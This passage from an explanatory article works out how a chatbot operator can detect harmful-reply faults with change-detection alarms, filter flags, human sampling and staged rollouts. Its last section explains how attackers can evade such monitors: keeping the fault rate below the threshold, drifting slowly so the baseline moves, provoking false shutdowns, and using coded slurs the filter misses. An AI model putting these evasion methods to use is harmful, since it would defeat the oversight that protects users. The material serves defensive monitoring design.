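Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how well such rules perform when false alarms are rare. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives the results in a convenient form. If the operator will accept one false alarm in every n observations, a threshold of b = log n is high enough. The average delay, in the worst case, is then roughly:

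delay in observations ≈ log n / D

D is the average amount that each observation adds to the score once the fault has begun. If the share of harmful replies rises from p₀ to p₁, then:

D = p₁ log(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) log((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

For Wren this is 0.02 × 5.30 − 0.98 × 0.0201, or 0.0863. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 hours (about six weeks), during which Wren writes ten million replies, the threshold is log 10,000,000, or 16.1. Dividing by 0.0863 gives a delay of 187 replies, a little over a minute. Four harmful replies within about 90 seconds would set off the alarm.

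Later work proved that no other rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that both sets of probabilities are known, and neither condition holds exactly for a chatbot.

### Flags, labels and samples

Nobody has perfect labels for every reply, so the operator has to use a weaker signal. It could count the filter's flags or have people read a random 1% of Wren's drafts. The table compares both methods with perfect labels, again allowing one false alarm per 1,000 hours. It assumes that the filter stays on and the reviewers make no mistakes.

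| What the alarm counts | Observations per hour | Threshold b | D | Observations needed | Delay | Harmful replies published by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels on every reply | 10,000 | 16.1 | 0.0863 | 187 | 1.1 minutes | 1 |
| Filter flags | 10,000 | 16.1 | 0.0087 | 1,862 | 11 minutes | 7 |
| Human review of a 1% sample | 100 | 11.5 | 0.0863 | 133 | 1.3 hours | 53 |

The filter flags 1.01% of replies normally and 2.58% during the fault. Because this is only a 2.6-fold increase, the alarm needs ten times as many replies to detect the fault as it would with perfect labels. Human review gives better information about each reply but covers so few replies that detection takes even longer.

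These delays are approximate. The alarm on the human sample needs at least three harmful replies to reach its threshold, and the sample contains two an hour during the fault, so a delay of about an hour and a half is more realistic than 1.3 hours.

Where the sample is taken and how accurate the reviewers are both matter more than that rounding. The reviewers should sample drafts from before the filter. If they read only published replies, the filter has already removed most of the evidence, and the delay grows to 6.7 hours. They also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly mark one harmless reply in 200 as harmful, the delay is 5.8 hours, even with an alarm that allows for such errors. Having a second reviewer check every reply marked harmful would fix most of this problem, and in a normal hour would usually mean rereading at most one reply. The sample adds 100 replies an hour to the 101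 flags. Three reviewers can't handle that many, so the operator needs a fourth.

The fastest realistic option is to feed the reviewers' verdicts on flagged replies into the alarm. Because the share of correct flags rises from 0.8% to 62%, about five verdicts are enough. Three reviewers can give those in about three minutes, during which Wren would publish two harmful replies.

Adding up evidence is not always necessary. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored individual answers and conversations, and stopped each one as soon as its safety score fell below a fixed threshold. They chose the threshold from labelled examples to limit false alarms. This simple rule was competitive with more elaborate sequential tests and raised the alarm earlier. However, Wren's operator wants to know whether the whole bot has changed, and one terrible score is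 weak evidence of that, even though it is reason enough to stop a conversation.

Schirmer and colleagues also found that their monitor was limited by the quality of the score it used. It caught nearly all the harmful replies using a filter trained for the task, but fewer than 80% of harmful conversations using a general-purpose filter on a different dataset.

### When the assumptions fail

The 11-minute delay depends mainly on knowing what share of replies the fault makes harmful. If that share is 1% instead of 2%, the same alarm takes about an hour and a half. Below about 0.85%, the score tends to fall, and the alarm may never sound.

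The operator can protect itself by designing the alarm for the smallest fault worth catching. An alarm designed for 1% would detect a 1% fault in about 39 minutes and a 2% fault in about 14, which is less than three minutes slower than an alarm designed for 2%. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) generalizes this idea by designing the alarm for the hardest case within a range, and shows that the extra delay in easier cases stays within a fixed factor.

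The formulas also assume that replies are independent, but Wren may write hundreds about the same news story. If a story about hate speech led the filter to wrongly flag 20 replies within a minute, those flags alone would set off the alarm. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that such dependence is normal in deployed systems, where users respond to earlier answers and the sources a model searches keep changing. It recommends looking for a change in how the system behaves given its recent history. A cruder remedy for Wren is to let each thread count toward the alarm only a few times an hour.

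Using the wrong statistical model can greatly delay detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied CUSUM to individual tokens to detect when a model starts making things up. A version that assumed the data followed normal distributions took 41 tokens to react, while the theoretical minimum was 1.3.

An alarm also needs a period of normal behaviour for comparison. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several monitors on long conversations with models. In a replay of recorded sessions, the best monitor detected only 6.7% of the changes. In a second experiment, the conversations meant to represent normal behaviour also deteriorated from the first turn. Tay and Lee Luda would have posed the same problem. The "repeat after me" command and the hateful sentences were probably there from launch, so an alarm calibrated on the first day would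 have treated them as normal.

### Live updates or a daily batch

Suppose that once a month trolls teach Wren something that causes the 2% fault. With live updates, the fault starts immediately. If the alarm takes 11 minutes to go off and the staff need another 19 to stop the bot, Wren publishes 20 harmful replies.

With a daily batch, the operator can test the new model before anyone uses it. If the test catches 80% of bad batches, the average falls to four harmful replies a month. But if testing takes two hours, Wren's knowledge is always between 2 and 26 hours out of date, or 14 hours on average. Suppose this delay makes one reply in 100 wrong or useless when live learning would have got it right. The operator would then be accepting 72,000 stale replies a month to avoid 16 harmful ones, or 4,500 for each harmful reply avoided.

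That trade-off looks poor for many services, but it depends heavily on how quickly the operator responds. If faults usually last 16 hours, the test prevents 512 harmful replies a month and causes about 140 stale replies for each harmful one prevented. Retrieval would improve the trade-off, because a bot that looks up recent posts doesn't need to have learned today's news. If retrieval corrected 95% of the stale replies, about seven would remain for each harmful reply prevented.

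In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that answered 40 questions with fixed answers and 10 whose answers changed over time. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, roughly the level of chance, but stayed nearly perfect on the fixed ones. A daily batch is much less extreme than never updating, but the result suggests focusing effort on questions whose answers change, since delay does little harm to the rest.

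Their main finding is a stronger argument for updating in batches. An alarm that compared the agents with a fixed period in the past kept going off as they learned, even though nothing was wrong. An alarm that compared them with their recent behaviour avoided this, but missed an attacker who changed slowly. Wren's operator faces the same problem with live updates, because the bot's normal behaviour keeps changing. With batches, the model stays fixed for a day, so a sudden change in behaviour must come from somewhere else, such as users, search results or the prompt. The operator can also return to yesterday's model.

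It is possible to monitor a model that keeps changing. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alarm for models that continue to adapt after release. The alarm works without labeled data and limits the chance of taking a model offline when its performance hasn't declined.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for the test before release that fits a daily batch well. The software gives the old and new models the same prompts and scores both sets of replies for toxicity. An imaginary gambler, starting with one unit of money, then bets that the scores differ. If the models behave alike, the gambler can't expect to profit. If the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units, the test concludes that the model has changed, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The operator can therefore check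 after every batch of prompts and stop as soon as the answer is clear. A tolerance setting allows small changes to pass.

Richter and colleagues tried this on three models whose safety training they deliberately removed, saving ten versions of each model as they did so. On Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 replies, and it needed fewer replies to detect the more altered ones. False alarms stayed below 5%. But the result depends on the prompts and the scoring. If no prompt mentions immigration, or the toxicity scorer rates "kettle" as harmless, the test will pass a batch that taught Wren the slur.

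After each release, the operator also has to reset the alarm thresholds. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced one model with a smaller one in a system meant to miss at most 10% of the time. The miss rate was 15.4% with thresholds based on the old model's scores and 8.9% with thresholds set on fresh data from the new model.

### Trying a change on 1% of users

An update that passes its tests can still go wrong in use, so the operator might release it to 1% of users first. Those users receive about 100 replies an hour. If the update has the 2% fault, they would see 0.4 harmful replies an hour, compared with 40 if everyone had the update.

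Limiting the release to a small group helps only a little if the operator relies on filter flags. The alarm still needs well over a thousand replies, because the number needed to detect a fault hardly depends on how quickly they arrive. At 100 replies an hour, that takes 13 hours. By then the small group has seen about five harmful replies, not many fewer than the seven that a full release would have produced in 11 minutes.

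Releasing the update to only 1% of users helps because reviewers can read every reply that group receives, which is as much work as reading a 1% sample of all replies. The fault takes 1.3 hours to find in both cases, but Wren publishes 53 harmful replies if the update has gone to everyone and about 0.5 if it has gone to 1%. If nobody acts for 16 hours, the public sees 640 harmful replies after a full release and about six after a 1% release.

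The operator then has to decide how long to wait. A four-hour trial produces 400 replies. At a 2% fault rate, about eight of them would be harmful, and there is only a 1.3% chance of two or fewer. But if a fault affects one reply in 1,000, there is a 67% chance that the trial will contain no example of it. So the operator might expand the trial from 1% to 10% for a day before releasing the update to everyone.

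A trial also reveals little about faults that only trolls trigger. If 200 of Wren's million users are trolls, a random 1% will include about two. The operator should ask testers to attack the new version during the trial instead of waiting for trolls. For an urgent repair, such as removing the cause of a fault already affecting everyone, a long trial would do more harm than good.

### When a false shutdown costs more than delay

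Pausing Wren for 30 minutes costs 5,000 replies. Waiting 30 minutes during a real fault publishes 20 harmful ones. If P is the probability that the alarm is right, pausing at once is the better choice when:

cost of a harmful reply / cost of a lost reply > 250 × (1 − P) / P

At a probability of 50%, a harmful reply has to be at least 250 times as bad as a lost one to justify stopping the bot, and at 10% it has to be 2,250 times as bad. A racist post is probably that much worse than a missed joke for a bot that chats in public for entertainment. But if a bot tells people whether to leave their homes during a flood, a lost reply could lead to a death, so the operator should keep it running until the evidence is strong.

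The operator can act on weaker evidence if it takes a milder step than a full pause, such as limiting Wren to private chats, because a false alarm then does much less harm.

False alarms can be made much rarer with little added delay, because the threshold depends on a logarithm. Allowing one false alarm per 100 hours instead of one per 1,000 shortens the detection delay with filter flags by only 1.6 minutes, which prevents about one harmful reply per fault. If every false alarm leads to a 30-minute pause, the looser setting loses 45,000 more replies per 1,000 hours. The stricter setting is clearly better here, and it also makes staff more likely to believe the alarm.

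### An attacker who knows the alarm

All these figures are for accidental faults, but a troll who understands the alarm can keep the fault small. If 0.8% of Wren's replies are harmful, the flag alarm designed for 2% may never go off, while Wren publishes 16 harmful replies an hour, or 384 a day. That is far more than the 20 it publishes during a larger fault that the operator stops in half an hour.

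A patient attacker can also change what counts as normal. In one of Helm and colleagues' simulations, an agent gradually began giving bad answers over 800 rounds. The alarm used recent behaviour as its baseline, so the baseline shifted with the attack and the alarm mostly didn't go off. The other agents ended up less accurate than after a sudden attack, which the alarm caught. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between allowing learning and stopping slow attackers. Wren's operator can limit the damage by also comparing each new version with one that people approved months ago.

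Other trolls may want the bot offline. They could ask Wren for harmless replies that quote slurs, and 20 flags in a minute would trigger a shutdown. The limit on how often one thread can count helps, as does having a reviewer take a quick look before a long pause.

The most damaging attack uses words the filter doesn't know. If the filter catches none of the replies that use "kettle" as a slur, the number of flags falls slightly during the fault, and Wren publishes all 200 harmful replies an hour. Even a filter that caught a third of them would not reliably set off the alarm. The random human sample, the slowest signal in the earlier comparison, is the only one that works here. Trolls can't test phrases against it as they can with a filter, because they can't tell which replies a person will read. It would still detect the fault in 1.3 hours, after about 270 harmful replies, if the reviewers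 could see enough of each thread to understand the word. It would also find the small 0.8% fault in about five hours.
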